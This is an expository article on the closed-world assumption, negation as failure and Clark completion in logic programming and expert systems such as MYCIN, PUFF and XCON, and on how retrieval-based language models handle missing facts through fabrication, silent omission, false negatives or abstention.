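# Closed-world reasoning and silent omission in expert systems and in language models that use retrieval and tools

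## Expert systems, closed worlds and four kinds of faulty or missing answer

An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge, usually written as if-then rules, to cases in a narrow field such as the diagnosis of lung disease. Researchers developed the technique from the mid-1960s on, and companies adopted it widely in the 1980s. An expert system reasons only from the facts and rules that its builders and users have given it, so its answers depend a good deal on how it handles missing facts. One common policy, called the closed-world assumption, is to treat anything the program can neither find nor derive as false. Language models that answer from fetched documents or database queries also have to handle missing facts, but no fixed rule determines how.

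*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) divides an expert system into two main parts, a knowledge base and an inference engine. The knowledge base stores facts and rules about the subject, and the inference engine applies them. If one rule leads from A to B and another from B to C, an engine that receives A will conclude C. The engine can also start from C as a goal and look for data that would establish it. A further component handles the dialogue with the user. MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections, asked questions in English sentences, but physicians could reply only with single words or standard phrases (McCarthy, 1984, *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*).

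*The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) reports that PUFF, a program for interpreting lung-function tests, had only 55 rules containing all its knowledge of lung diagnosis. One rule concludes, with a strength of 0.9, that a patient's obstructive airways disease is emphysema if the obstruction and a gas-diffusion defect are both at least mild and two measures of lung volume exceed set thresholds. PUFF used the engine from MYCIN, with the rules about infections removed. Engineers drew the 55 rules from a lung physiologist and 100 selected cases, then compared the program's diagnoses with expert diagnoses on 150 other cases. Agreement ranged from about 90% to 100%, depending on the disease and on how closely the diagnoses had to match in severity.

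No medical textbook of the time recorded those rules, which partly explains why people built such systems. Feigenbaum's group had concluded that a program's problem-solving power comes mainly from specialist knowledge and only secondarily from the generality of its reasoning method. A few people held much of that knowledge and could not readily state it. Good advice was also scarce. Buchanan and Shortliffe cite a study of a 500-bed community hospital in which a panel of experts judged 66% of the antibiotic treatments it reviewed to be clearly irrational. In industry the motive was money. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe a program at the Digital Equipment Corporation that grew from about 750 rules to 3,500 and configured over 97% of the orders for one line of computers. A National Academies report reproduces survey answers from 86 users of expert-system tools.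 The benefits they named included preserving expertise and advising inexperienced staff.

Bobrow and colleagues also point out that systems of this kind often hold their knowledge explicitly without specifying its limits. A rule base may contain everything relevant to a case or only half of it, and nothing in the rules shows which.

### The flight that is not in the timetable

A flight timetable is the standard example of a closed world. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) imagines searching an airline's database for an entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse. There is no such entry, so the reader concludes that the flight does not make that connection. The database does not contain this negative fact, but the reader infers it by assuming that the airline lists every connection it operates.

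Under the opposite policy, the open-world assumption, any statement the system can neither derive nor refute stays unknown. A timetable read this way would need a separate entry for every route the airline does not fly. Reiter points out in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978) that such negative facts, for example that Air Canada has no direct flight from Vancouver to Moscow or from Toronto to Bombay, vastly outnumber the positive ones. The closed-world assumption lets the timetable list only the flights that exist and leave the negative facts implied.

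The closed-world rule is reliable only if the list is complete. In Reiter's example, nobody knows whether Air Canada flies direct from Vancouver to Chicago. The database has no entry for the route, so the rule gives the answer "no", which turns ignorance into a definite claim. *The Closed World Assumption*, teaching material from the University of Texas at Austin, makes the same point with two records that are searched in the same way but differ in completeness. If a registrar's database shows no English course for a student, it is reasonable to conclude that the student took none, but if a name is missing from someone's list of Facebook friends, nothing follows about whether the two people know each other.

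The same distinction now matters for AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks by consulting records and acting on them. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives the example of a request to deploy a piece of software. The record shows that the software passed its tests but contains nothing about approval. If the record of approvals is complete, the software has not been approved and the agent should refuse, but if the record is incomplete, the agent should ask.

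### One question, four answers

Suppose an airline flies direct from Vancouver to Chicago twice every Monday, at 8:00 and 18:00, but its timetable lists only the morning flight because of a clerical error. The timetable's coverage, the share of relevant true facts it contains, is one half. A traveller asks a system that uses this timetable which direct flights leave on Monday. We can distinguish four possible replies.

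| Outcome | Reply | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | "There are flights at 8:00 and at noon." | The system made up the noon flight, without support in its source. |
| Silent omission | "There is a flight at 8:00." | The reply is true, but it leaves out the evening flight and gives no sign of a gap. |
| False negative | "The 8:00 flight is the only one." | The system denies the existence of a flight that does exist. |
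| Abstention | "I cannot give a full list, because this timetable may be incomplete." | The system states openly that it cannot answer. |

Whether a reply is a fabrication depends on the system's sources, while whether it is a false negative depends on the facts. If the system had guessed that there was an 18:00 flight, the guess would have been correct but still a fabrication. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) makes this distinction for language models, where the usual word, "hallucination", is used loosely both for answers that are wrong and for answers that lack support in the knowledge base, whether or not they are wrong. The false negative in the table is the reverse case, because it follows from the timetable by the closed-world rule but is false.

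Silent omissions and false negatives are very similar. The two replies above differ by one word, "only". A traveller who asks for the Monday flights and hears of one will probably assume there are no others, and will miss the evening flight in either case. The distinction is still worth keeping because only the false negative contains a false statement, which somebody could check and find wrong.

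A system that answers only from its records can still state falsehoods, as well as leave things out. In a false negative, a gap in the record produces a definite false statement, and the system may then derive further false conclusions from it. The Texas material describes a rule that drops a company from the list of approved suppliers if the database shows no order from it in the last 24 months. If a clerk forgot to enter last month's order, and it was the only one in that period, the program will report that the company is no longer an approved supplier. That report is specific, false and fully derived from the rules, and its reader is no better off than if the program had invented it. A similar problem arose during the construction of PUFF, whose expert encountered both gaps in the rules and, in Feigenbaum's words, "incorrect diagnoses that were logical consequences" of the rules as they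 stood. Feigenbaum does not trace particular misdiagnoses to particular gaps, so the case shows only that valid derivation from a partial rule set did not prevent errors.

Abstention avoids false statements, but it can also be a mistake. If the timetable is complete and the traveller asks about a noon flight that it doesn't list, the right reply is "no", not "I cannot say". Under-closure is answering "unknown" when complete evidence justifies "no", and over-closure is answering "no" when the evidence is incomplete. According to *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), earlier work on language models treats missing support as a reason to abstain, hedge or ask for clarification, and does not test when absence itself justifies a negative answer.

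### Language models that look things up

A language model on its own answers from what training left in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Nobody can look up a fact there or correct it by editing an entry. Retrieval-augmented generation gives the model documents to work from. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. For every question, a component called the retriever scores how well the passages match and selects the best few, typically five or ten in training. The language model then takes the question and a retrieved passage as input and generates an answer. To calculate the probability of an answer, the simpler of their two versions multiplies the weight the retriever gives each retrieved passage by the probability of the answer given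 that passage, then adds up the results. Retrieval should let the model take a date or a name from a text instead of producing a plausible one, and let people inspect the text and replace it when it goes out of date.

Tool calls extend the idea of retrieval from stored documents to any outside software. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) breaks the process into steps. The model selects a tool, such as a search engine or a database, and writes a call with the tool's name and the arguments to run it on. The tool returns data, and the model uses the data to write its reply. OpenAI's web search tool works this way, and a reasoning model can refine its searches as it reads the results. In an early study, *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate between written reasoning and queries to a simple Wikipedia interface. They found that on question answering and fact checking,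 this overcame the hallucination and accumulating error that were common when the model reasoned without looking anything up. Tools should reduce fabrication for much the same reason as retrieval, and they can also supply facts that no training text contains, such as today's seat availability.

There is good evidence that looking things up reduces fabrication. In Lewis and colleagues' study, human judges compared 452 pairs of generated quiz questions. They found the retrieval model more factual in 42.7% of the pairs, and a similar model without retrieval more factual in 7.1%. The same is true of later, much stronger models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking had error rates of 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7% on three tests of factual accuracy with browsing disabled, and 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0% with browsing enabled.

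The rates fall but do not reach zero, partly because language models can draw on more than the sources they are given. The expert system PUFF could use only its 55 rules and the patient's data, but a language model with retrieval can also use what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues counted this as a strength because, on one set of questions, their model was right in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. The same ability lets a model fill gaps in its documents with made-up information. Retrieval alone therefore does not confine a model to a closed world, and a developer who wants that has to add instructions, training or checks to keep the model to its sources.

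*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that splits an answer into single claims, compares each with the retrieved text, and removes, replaces or rewrites the unsupported ones. According to the paper, plain deletion is safe but discards information. This kind of check tests only the claims that an answer contains, so it can catch the invented noon flight but not the missing evening flight. Even a careful reading of the timetable would not reveal the evening flight.

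Figures from ordinary use suggest a similar trade-off. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for the older model o3, but the number of correct claims per response also fell from 7.7 to 7.2. This is weak evidence because both models could browse the web, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of looking things up, and a response with fewer claims may still include everything the user needed. But a count of false claims alone cannot show whether limiting a system to what it can look up removes errors or replaces them with a different kind that is harder to see, since an answer can contain fewer false claims simply by containing less.

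## How a missing fact becomes a "no"

Reiter's flight example relies on a rule that he stated formally in a 1977 report, published as a book chapter in 1978. If no proof of a positive ground fact exists, the system assumes that the fact is false. A ground fact names particular individuals, as in "Flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse", unlike a general rule such as "all flights from Boston to Los Angeles serve meals". A positive fact contains no "not".

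### Four facts and eight denials

Reiter illustrates the rule with a database of four teachers and three students. Call the teachers Ann, Ben, Carol and Dan, and the students Xavier, Yusuf and Zoe. The database contains four facts:

- Ann teaches Xavier.
- Ann teaches Yusuf.
- Ben teaches Yusuf.
- Carol teaches Zoe.

The same facts give different answers to the question "Who does not teach Yusuf?" under the open-world and closed-world assumptions. Under the open-world assumption, the answer is an empty list. The database has no fact stating that Carol or Dan does not teach Yusuf, so ordinary logic leaves both cases unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is Carol and Dan. Belardinelli and colleagues now use this contrast to test language models.

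Four teachers and three students make twelve possible pairs. The database lists four of them, so the rule adds eight denials, which nobody has to store. To find who does not teach Yusuf, a program finds the teachers who provably do, Ann and Ben, and removes them from the list of all teachers. Reiter proved that a program can answer more complicated closed-world questions by breaking them into simple lookups and combining the results, as long as the added denials do not contradict the database.

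As with the Vancouver–Chicago route, the rule means the clerk cannot record that the school does not know whether Ann teaches Zoe. Reiter nevertheless thought that most applications justified assuming complete knowledge.

If a database contains rules as well as facts, the system may answer "no" only after failing to derive the fact, which takes more work than looking it up. In another of Reiter's examples, an inventory's supplier table lists Acme as supplying only part p1. A rule adds that whoever supplies a part also supplies its subparts, and p3 is a subpart of p1. A search of the table for Acme and p3 finds nothing, but the rule implies that Acme supplies p3.

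### Negation as failure

*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978), published in the same volume as Reiter's chapter, describes how a program can establish that no proof exists. If every possible proof of P fails, the program may infer "not P". Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules, already worked this way. Here is a small program in the style of Prolog for a library with two books.

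```
book(emma).
book(dracula).
borrowed(emma).
out(X) :- borrowed(X).
out(X) :- at_binder(X).
available(X) :- book(X), not out(X).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and X stands for anything. So the last line means that X is available if X is a book and X is not out. When a reader asks whether *Dracula* is available, the program proceeds as follows.

1. It finds the one rule that concludes `available(X)` and sets X to `dracula`. It now has two goals, `book(dracula)` and `not out(dracula)`.
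2. The first goal matches a stored fact and succeeds.
3. For the second goal, the program sets the "not" aside and starts a separate attempt to prove `out(dracula)`.
4. The first rule for `out` requires `borrowed(dracula)`. The only loan on record is *Emma*, so this route fails.
5. The second rule requires `at_binder(dracula)`. The program contains no facts about the binder, so this route fails too.
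6. No rules for `out` remain. The attempt to prove `out(dracula)` has failed, so `not out(dracula)` succeeds, and the program answers that *Dracula* is available.

If the reader asks about *Emma*, the separate attempt to prove `out(emma)` succeeds at step 4, so the goal `not out(emma)` fails. Because there is no other rule for proving that a book is available, the answer is "no".

In this program, "not" means that an attempt at proof has failed. If a clerk forgets to enter a loan of *Dracula*, the program runs the same six steps, wrongly concludes that the book is not on loan, and gives the reader an unqualified "yes".

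### From "if" to "if and only if"

Read literally, the rules do not justify step 6. Under them, a book is out if someone has borrowed it or if it is at the binder, but these need not be the only ways to be out. A thief could have taken *Dracula*, for example. Clark's answer was that the programmer has implicitly given a stronger set of statements. He called this set the completed database, and others call it Clark's completion.

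To construct it, we collect all the rules that have the same conclusion, join their conditions with "or", and replace "if" with "if and only if". For the library this gives:

- X is a book if and only if X is *Emma* or X is *Dracula*.
- X is borrowed if and only if X is *Emma*.
- Nothing is at the binder.
- X is out if and only if X is borrowed or X is at the binder.
- X is available if and only if X is a book and X is not out.

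The completion also states that different names stand for different things, so *Emma* and *Dracula* are different books. Ordinary logic can now prove that *Dracula* is not out, which it could not do before. *Dracula* is not *Emma*, so nobody has borrowed it, and nothing is at the binder. Those are the only two ways a book can be out.

When a program has no facts about who has a property, its completion denies that anyone has it. A lecture example in *Logic Programming* (Simpson, 2012) uses a program which records that Elizabeth is English and that Mary and James are Scottish, with rules that anyone English, Scottish or Welsh is British. The program has no entry for anyone Welsh, so its completion includes the statement that nobody is Welsh.

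Clark proved that negation as failure is sound relative to the completion, meaning that every "not" it produces follows logically from the completed database. But the completed database may not be true of the library. If thieves do take books, for example, the fourth line is false.

The problem with negation as failure, Kowalski argues in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, is that it supplies the "only if" half of every definition, whether or not anyone intended it. His examples come from a program that represented the British Nationality Act of 1981. According to COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, the program's developers accepted the assumption that definitions are complete because the legislation often specifies every case in which a term applies. Sometimes the Act states the "only if" explicitly. One subsection provides that nobody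 shall have the status of a Commonwealth citizen or British subject otherwise than under the Act. Where the Act has no such provision, the program supplies one anyway. Kowalski proposed that programmers declare which definitions are complete and that the program use negation as failure only on those.

Reiter's rule and Clark's procedure usually agree, but not always. Suppose a program's only rule is "p if p". Any attempt to prove p leads back to p, so no proof exists and Reiter's rule gives "not p". A Prolog program that tries to prove p loops forever without answering. The completion, "p if and only if p", is true whether p is true or false, so it does not imply "not p" either. *Artificial Intelligence* textbooks therefore describe the procedure as finite failure, and *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a chapter from one of them, explains that it draws no conclusion if the search does not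 stop.

Simpson adds a more general limit. Once a program's language is rich enough, no algorithm can work out everything that Reiter's rule makes false, because no algorithm can always recognise that a proof does not exist. Reiter's databases avoid this problem because they cover only a fixed, finite set of named individuals. The completion is easier to obtain because we can write it directly from the program's text.

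### New facts that overturn old conclusions

Suppose the librarian now adds one line to the program, `at_binder(dracula)`. Step 5 succeeds, *Dracula* is out, and the program no longer concludes that it is available. The librarian caused this conclusion to be withdrawn by adding a true fact, without removing or correcting anything.

In ordinary logic, anything that follows from a set of statements still follows when more statements are added. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and they call reasoning that lacks it non-monotonic. *Complete Knowledge Assumption* gives an example of non-monotonic reasoning in which the conclusion changes several times. A travel program assumes that a resort is away from the beach unless it has information to the contrary. When someone enters that the resort is on the beach, the program drops that assumption and infers that guests can swim there. When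 someone adds that the resort is on an enclosed bay by a big city, the program withdraws the conclusion about swimming, because another rule treats such water as unsuitable. When someone adds that the resort is in British Columbia, which the rules treat as an exception, the program concludes again that guests can swim there.

Each answer was right by the rules at the time, but people or programs may have relied on an earlier answer that has since changed. Reiter's 1978 paper on default reasoning describes an automated travel consultant that, without other information, assumes a traveller will start from Palo Alto and plans a whole trip on that basis. It then receives the actual starting point, Los Angeles. The first leg of the plan is now wrong, and perhaps the last, but the rest may be fine. To find the parts that need changing, the program must have stored the assumptions behind each conclusion.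 Reiter sketches a scheme for doing this but leaves its details open. Without such a scheme, a program can't distinguish a stored "no" that came from a missing fact from one that somebody entered, and the "no" may remain after the fact is added.

### When the denials contradict the database

The closed-world rule can also produce a contradiction, even when every entry in the database is true. Suppose the database contains only "A or B". Neither A nor B can be proved from that entry, so the rule adds both "not A" and "not B", which together contradict "A or B".

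Reiter states the problem with abstract letters, but another example in his report shows how naturally it arises. A database records that each of four people is in one of two cities, but it gives the exact city for only two of them. An open-world system can answer that the third person is in one city or the other. A closed-world system finds no proof that she is in the first city and no proof that she is in the second, so it denies both. These denials contradict the record that she is in one of the two. The rule fails here because it assumes that the database contains no partial information of this kind.

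Reiter proved that this problem does not arise in a large class of databases, those made up of Horn clauses. If such a database is consistent to begin with, it stays consistent after the closed-world rule adds its denials. A clause is a list of simple statements joined by "or", any of which may have "not" in front, and we can rewrite any database entry in this form. A clause is Horn if at most one of its statements is positive. The rule "C if A and B" is Horn because it means "not A, or not B, or C", where only C is positive. A plain fact is also Horn, as is a prohibition such as "not both A and B", which has no positive statements. "A or B" has two positive statements, so it is not Horn.

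Reiter credits van Emden, another researcher on logic programming, with an explanation of when the closed-world rule is safe. The rule keeps as true only the facts that hold in every situation compatible with the database. It is safe if those facts form a situation that is itself compatible with the database. For "A or B" there are three compatible situations: A alone, B alone, and both. No fact holds in all three, so the rule keeps neither A nor B, which violates the database. This never happens with consistent Horn clauses, because no Horn clause requires one of several things to be true without specifying which.

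A Horn database stays consistent under the closed-world assumption. Reiter did not claim that only Horn databases do, and he knew of no exact description of the databases that do. Jaffar et al. (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved the converse of Clark's result for Horn programs: if the completion implies that a ground fact is false, the attempt to prove that fact fails after finitely many steps.

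The library program is not Horn, because in ordinary logic "available if a book and not out" means "not a book, or out, or available", which has two positive statements. If we read the program that way and apply Reiter's rule, we get the contradiction again. *Dracula* is a book, so it must be out or available. Ordinary logic can prove neither, so Reiter's rule denies both. Prolog avoids this by always settling whether a book is out before it settles whether the book is available.

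That works as long as no statement depends on itself, directly or through other rules. Reiter gives the example of two defaults, "B if A is not provable" and "A if B is not provable". A system concludes B if it starts with the first default and A if it starts with the second. With the single rule "A if not A", the completion is a contradiction. According to *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, if the rules contain no such circular dependence, the completion is always consistent and makes every statement either true or false. Our library program meets this condition.

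### How likely a "no" is to be wrong

A database can be consistent without being complete. If the clerk had lost half the lessons, the school database would still be consistent, but every query about a lost lesson would return "no". Whether a missing entry is good evidence that a fact is false depends on how much the source covers and how likely the fact was in the first place.

Let p be the probability that a fact is true before anyone consults the source. Let r be the source's coverage, here the probability that it records the fact if the fact is true, and suppose that it contains no false entries. A fact can be absent from the source in two ways. It may be true and unrecorded, which has probability p(1 − r), or it may be false, which has probability 1 − p. The two add up to 1 − pr. The probability that an unrecorded fact is true after all is therefore

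P(true | not recorded) = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

If 1% of candidate facts are true (p = 0.01) and the source records 95% of the true ones (r = 0.95), then 10,000 candidates include 100 true facts, of which the source records 95. The 9,905 missing candidates include 5 true ones, so a "no" is wrong about 0.05% of the time. If p = 0.5 and r = 0.6, then 1,000 candidates include 500 true facts, of which the source records 300. The 700 missing candidates include 200 true ones, so a "no" is wrong about 29% of the time. Swapping the two values of r changes these error rates to about 0.4% and 4.8%.

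| | Coverage 60% | Coverage 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of candidates true | 0.4% of "no" answers wrong | 0.05% wrong |
| 50% of candidates true | 29% wrong | 4.8% wrong |

A source with 60% coverage of rare facts gives a more reliable "no" than one with 95% coverage of common facts. If coverage is complete, as Reiter's rule assumes, r is 1 and the formula gives zero. If coverage is zero, the formula gives p, so the missing entry is no evidence either way. Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot, which orbits the Sun and is too small for any telescope to detect, is an example of zero coverage.

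The 0.05% offers little reassurance because it is the share of all "no" answers that are wrong. The source still misses one in twenty true facts, and anyone who asks about one of those will get a false "no". The right value of p also depends on who is asking. An airline flies between very few of the world's pairs of cities, so p is tiny for a pair picked at random. But travellers ask about routes they have some reason to expect, and p may well be a half for Vancouver to Chicago. With 95% coverage, the chance that a "no" is wrong then rises from 0.05% to nearly 5%, even though the timetable is the same.

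Logic textbooks traditionally list the argument from ignorance, "nobody has shown that it is true, so it is false", among the fallacies. Oaksford and Hahn (*A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, 2004) argue that some versions of it are legitimate probabilistic reasoning, and that the textbook examples are weak because of their content. The formula supports this, since the same form of argument gives an error of 0.05% in one case and 29% in another.

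It also shows what a strict open-world policy gives up. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of large knowledge bases, argues that none can ever be complete and that a missing statement should therefore count as unknown. Under that rule, a system with 500 of Bob Dylan's songs on file would have to answer "maybe" when asked whether he wrote the anthem of Vanuatu, unless it had other grounds for a "no", such as the name of a different composer. That answer is logically correct, but almost no songwriter has written that anthem, so p is tiny, and the formula never gives a result higher than p. "Almost certainly not" would be a better answer, though it would rest more on what we know about anthems than on the gap in the file.

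### "I would have heard of it"

People routinely make this kind of estimate without writing down probabilities. In *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, Collins, Warnock and colleagues (1975) studied how people do this and built some of the methods into SCHOLAR, a program that taught geography through dialogue. Two years before Reiter's report, they distinguished closed worlds, such as a complete catalogue of lunar rocks, from open ones, such as geography. They recommended marking complete sets, because these are rare, and treating everything else as open, an early form of the local closed-world assumption.

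SCHOLAR first looked for a contradiction. Asked whether São Paulo is in Chile, it answered "no" because it had São Paulo stored as being in Brazil. This inference depends on a small closed-world assumption, that a city has only one location. Collins and colleagues noticed that people make the same assumption and are sometimes wrong. One person denied that Philadelphia is in New Jersey because it is in Pennsylvania, but there is also a Philadelphia in Mississippi, and there could have been one in New Jersey without his knowing.

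When SCHOLAR found no contradiction, it could fall back on what Collins and colleagues call the lack-of-knowledge inference: if this were true, I would know about it. The inference depends on the fact being important enough that the source would have recorded it. Suppose the question is whether Guyana produces rubber, and SCHOLAR has nothing stored about it. The program checks how important rubber is among the products of Peru and Colombia, which it lists as rubber producers, and how detailed its information on Guyana's agriculture is. If that information includes products less important than rubber is for Peru and Colombia, rubber should have appeared, so its absence is evidence that Guyana doesn't produce it. If the information on Guyana is sparse, the absence means little.

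The inference can still fail. Collins and colleagues asked a person whether any South American country besides Venezuela had oil. He replied "not particularly", and added that Venezuela was the only one making money from it. They reconstruct his reasoning this way. He had no other country stored as a producer, and he knew facts about those countries that were less important than oil, so he concluded that he would have known if they had it. He was wrong, because other countries were earning money from oil, though less than Venezuela. Although oil was important in general, these industries were not important enough for him to have heard of them.

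In a later paper, *Fragments of a Theory of Human Plausible Reasoning*, Collins lists seven conditions that make the inference more certain, based on about 60 answers from four people. His example is that Henry Kissinger cannot be six foot six, because we would have heard. The conclusion is safer if the person is prominent, if we know a lot about him, especially his appearance, and if we know of other unusually tall politicians. Each of these raises r, the chance that we would have the fact if it were true. Another condition is that the fact is unlikely to begin with. That lowers p, and Collins points out that it also makes the fact more remarkable, which raises r.

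One of his respondents worked out how r can vary within a single source. He thought the Nile was longer than the Mekong because a book on rivers he had read at school included the Nile and the Amazon but not the Mekong. Then he hesitated, since the book might reflect "just an American view". A book that covers long rivers well in general may cover them badly in Southeast Asia, and if so, its average coverage is the wrong figure to use for the Mekong.

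Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, tested two of the conditions. They gave 14 undergraduates short stories and asked them to rate how likely an event was, from −5 for certainly not to +5 for certainly. In one story, a niece remembers seeing an oriole and a starling but not a robin, and the question is whether she has seen a robin and forgotten. Without any information about what the person remembered, the average rating was 1.26. It fell to −0.10 when the story said that a novice in the subject could not remember the event, and to −1.46 when the person was an expert. Importance also mattered, since failure to remember lowered the rating of memorable events from 2.39 to −0.97, but that of less memorable ones only from 0.12 to −0.59.

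These experiments were small, and the students judged other people's memories rather than their own. Still, their judgments varied as they should under the formula and were much more discriminating than Reiter's rule, which gives the same "no" whatever the source or question.

A second experiment, with another 14 students, produced the opposite of what Gentner and Collins expected. They had predicted that a person who remembered five similar things would seem more knowledgeable than one who remembered two, so a failure to remember a sixth would count for more. But the average rating fell by 1.32 points when the person remembered two things and by only 0.63 when the person remembered five, so these students did not treat a longer list as a more complete one. Gentner and Collins suspect that the longer list drew attention to how common such experiences were and away from how much the person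 knew.

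## What rule-based systems did when a fact was unknown

The builders of many expert systems never stated a policy on missing facts. MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections, was running before Reiter's 1977 report, so its builders could not have taken their policy from him. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes the program as it stood in 1975, with about 200 rules. We have to follow one of those rules step by step to see what the program did with an unknown fact.

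### A MYCIN rule with one fact missing

MYCIN reasoned about 65 parameters, such as the site of a culture or whether the patient has a fever. It stored each possible value with a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1. A factor of +1 means the value is known to be correct, and −1 means it is effectively disproved. Zero means either that there is no evidence or that the evidence for and against is balanced, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

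A rule's conclusion follows only if all its conditions hold. The most common condition tests whether a parameter has a particular value. It holds if the certainty factor for that value is above 0.2, a threshold the developers chose empirically.

If an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic, one MYCIN rule concludes with a strength of 0.8 that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. MYCIN takes the lowest of the three conditions' certainty factors as its confidence in all three together, then multiplies it by the rule's strength. The middle column below follows Shortliffe's example, and the last column repeats it with one fact missing.

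| | Aerobic: 0.6 | Aerobic: unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Gram-negative | 1.0, holds | 1.0, holds |
| Rod-shaped | 0.8, holds | 0.8, holds |
| Aerobic | 0.6, holds | 0, fails |
| Confidence in the conditions | 0.6 | none |
| Certainty added for Enterobacteriaceae | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | none |

MYCIN tries to find the missing fact before it skips the rule. If the fact is something a laboratory reports, the program asks the physician first and tries to deduce the value from other rules only if the physician doesn't have it. If the fact takes judgment, such as whether an organism is a contaminant, the program tries its rules first and asks only if they are inadequate. The physician can answer UNKNOWN to any question. When neither route produces a value, the condition fails and the rule, in Shortliffe's words, "is simply ignored". MYCIN records no evidence against the Enterobacteriaceae and moves on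 to the next rule. The 0.48 never enters the patient's record, and the list of conclusions doesn't show that it is missing.

Weak evidence has the same effect as no evidence. If the factor for "aerobic" were 0.20, the rule would fail, just as it does when the value is UNKNOWN. At 0.21, it would succeed and add 0.168.

MYCIN would also have dropped the rule if the laboratory had established that the organism was not aerobic. An early version treated false conditions differently from unknown ones, because some rules had an "else" clause with an alternative conclusion. MYCIN drew that conclusion if the conditions were known to be false, but ignored the rule if their truth was uncertain. The rule at the top of every consultation had an else clause, which MYCIN used to inform the physician that the patient did not need treatment. The developers later removed else clauses because rules seldom used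 them.

One unknown fact can change the order of MYCIN's diagnoses. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces parts of a consultation in which MYCIN ranked *E. coli* first, at 0.74, and *Bacteroides* second, at 0.70. When a new rule supports a hypothesis that already has some support, MYCIN calculates the total as X + Y(1 − X), where X is the existing certainty and Y is the certainty from the new rule. Three rules had raised *E. coli* to 0.47, then 0.55, then 0.74, so Y for the third rule was about 0.42. That rule compares the organism with the known members of its category, so MYCIN cannot use it until it has established the category. If the category had stayed unknown and nothing else had changed, *E. coli* would have stopped at 0.55 and ranked second, in a list that looked just as complete to the physician.

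### How far the closed-world label fits MYCIN

There are good reasons not to call MYCIN a closed-world system. A hypothesis that no rule supports gets a certainty factor of 0, whereas Reiter's closed-world assumption would make it false. The factor falls below zero only when there is evidence against the hypothesis, which many of MYCIN's rules supply. One rule, for example, concludes that a streptococcus from a throat culture is probably not of the group D subtype.

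The program was also designed to avoid unknowns. Physicians could attach a number from −10 to 10 to an answer, or give several answers at once. A physician asked whether an organism grew in clumps, chains or pairs could enter 6 for clumps, 3 for chains and −8 for pairs. Shortliffe points out that without this option the same physician might have typed UNKNOWN, which would have given the program much less information.

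MYCIN's top rule required the program to consider organisms that no current culture had revealed, such as those in a hidden abscess, before it recommended drugs. A negative culture therefore did not count as proof that an organism was absent. Some rules also tested whether a fact was unknown, instead of treating an unknown fact as false. One applied to certain gram-negative rods only if the organism's category was not known, and then added weak evidence (0.1) for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

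Other conditions treated missing evidence as a "not". MYCIN's rule language had several functions for saying that a parameter does not have some value, and two of them treat missing evidence in opposite ways. THOUGHTNOT holds only if the certainty factor is below −0.2, so it needs evidence against the value. NOTSAME holds whenever the factor is 0.2 or less, so it also holds when there is no evidence and the factor is zero. Suppose a rule requires that the organism is not a streptococcus, and MYCIN has no information about the organism's identity. The condition fails if it is written with THOUGHTNOT, but with NOTSAME it holds and the rule can go on to a conclusion. NOTSAME is in effect negation as failure with a threshold, and rule authors could use it before Clark described negation as failure in 1978.

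An organism has only one identity, so once MYCIN had established that identity for certain, it also ruled out every competing identity by setting it to −1. SCHOLAR made the same kind of inference when it denied that São Paulo was in Chile.

The closed-world label fits conditions written with NOTSAME, but not MYCIN's general treatment of hypotheses. A system can still leave things out without treating the unknown as false. In the worked example, MYCIN did not rule out that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, so it did not produce a false negative. It gave the physician one less reason to consider that family, which is closer to a silent omission.

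### Rules that fire because nothing is recorded

In OPS5, a missing fact can cause a program to act. XCON, which configured computer orders for Digital, used this rule language. *OPS5 User's Manual* (Forgy, 1981) describes a program as a set of rules that operate on a shared store called working memory. On each cycle, the interpreter finds the rules whose conditions match working memory, selects one and carries out its actions, which usually change working memory. A condition with a minus sign in front of it is negated, which means it holds if no item in working memory matches it.

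A configuration rule might look like this:

```
(p add-cable
    (drive ^name <d>)
  - (cable ^connects <d>)
  -->
    (make cable ^connects <d>))
```

The letter `p` introduces a rule and its name, `<d>` stands for any drive, and the arrow separates the conditions from the action. If working memory contains a drive but no cable connecting it, the rule adds a cable.

Suppose a customer ordered the cable, but the clerk left it out when entering the order. The negated condition holds, so the rule fires and the program adds a second, unnecessary cable. In MYCIN's worked example, a missing fact instead stopped a rule from firing.

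The closed-world label fits negated conditions in OPS5 well, although the manual describes them only as a form of matching. Whether the closed-world assumption is reasonable depends on where the items come from. Working memory contains every cable that the program has added and not removed, so for those cables "none recorded" does mean "none added". Once the rule has fired, the new cable makes the negated condition false. For parts that a person has to enter, a negated condition is only as reliable as the data entry. *Not Conditional Element*, a page from the documentation of the later rule language CLIPS, justifies the feature by saying that "sometimes the lack of information is meaningful", but the language leaves it to the programmer to know when.

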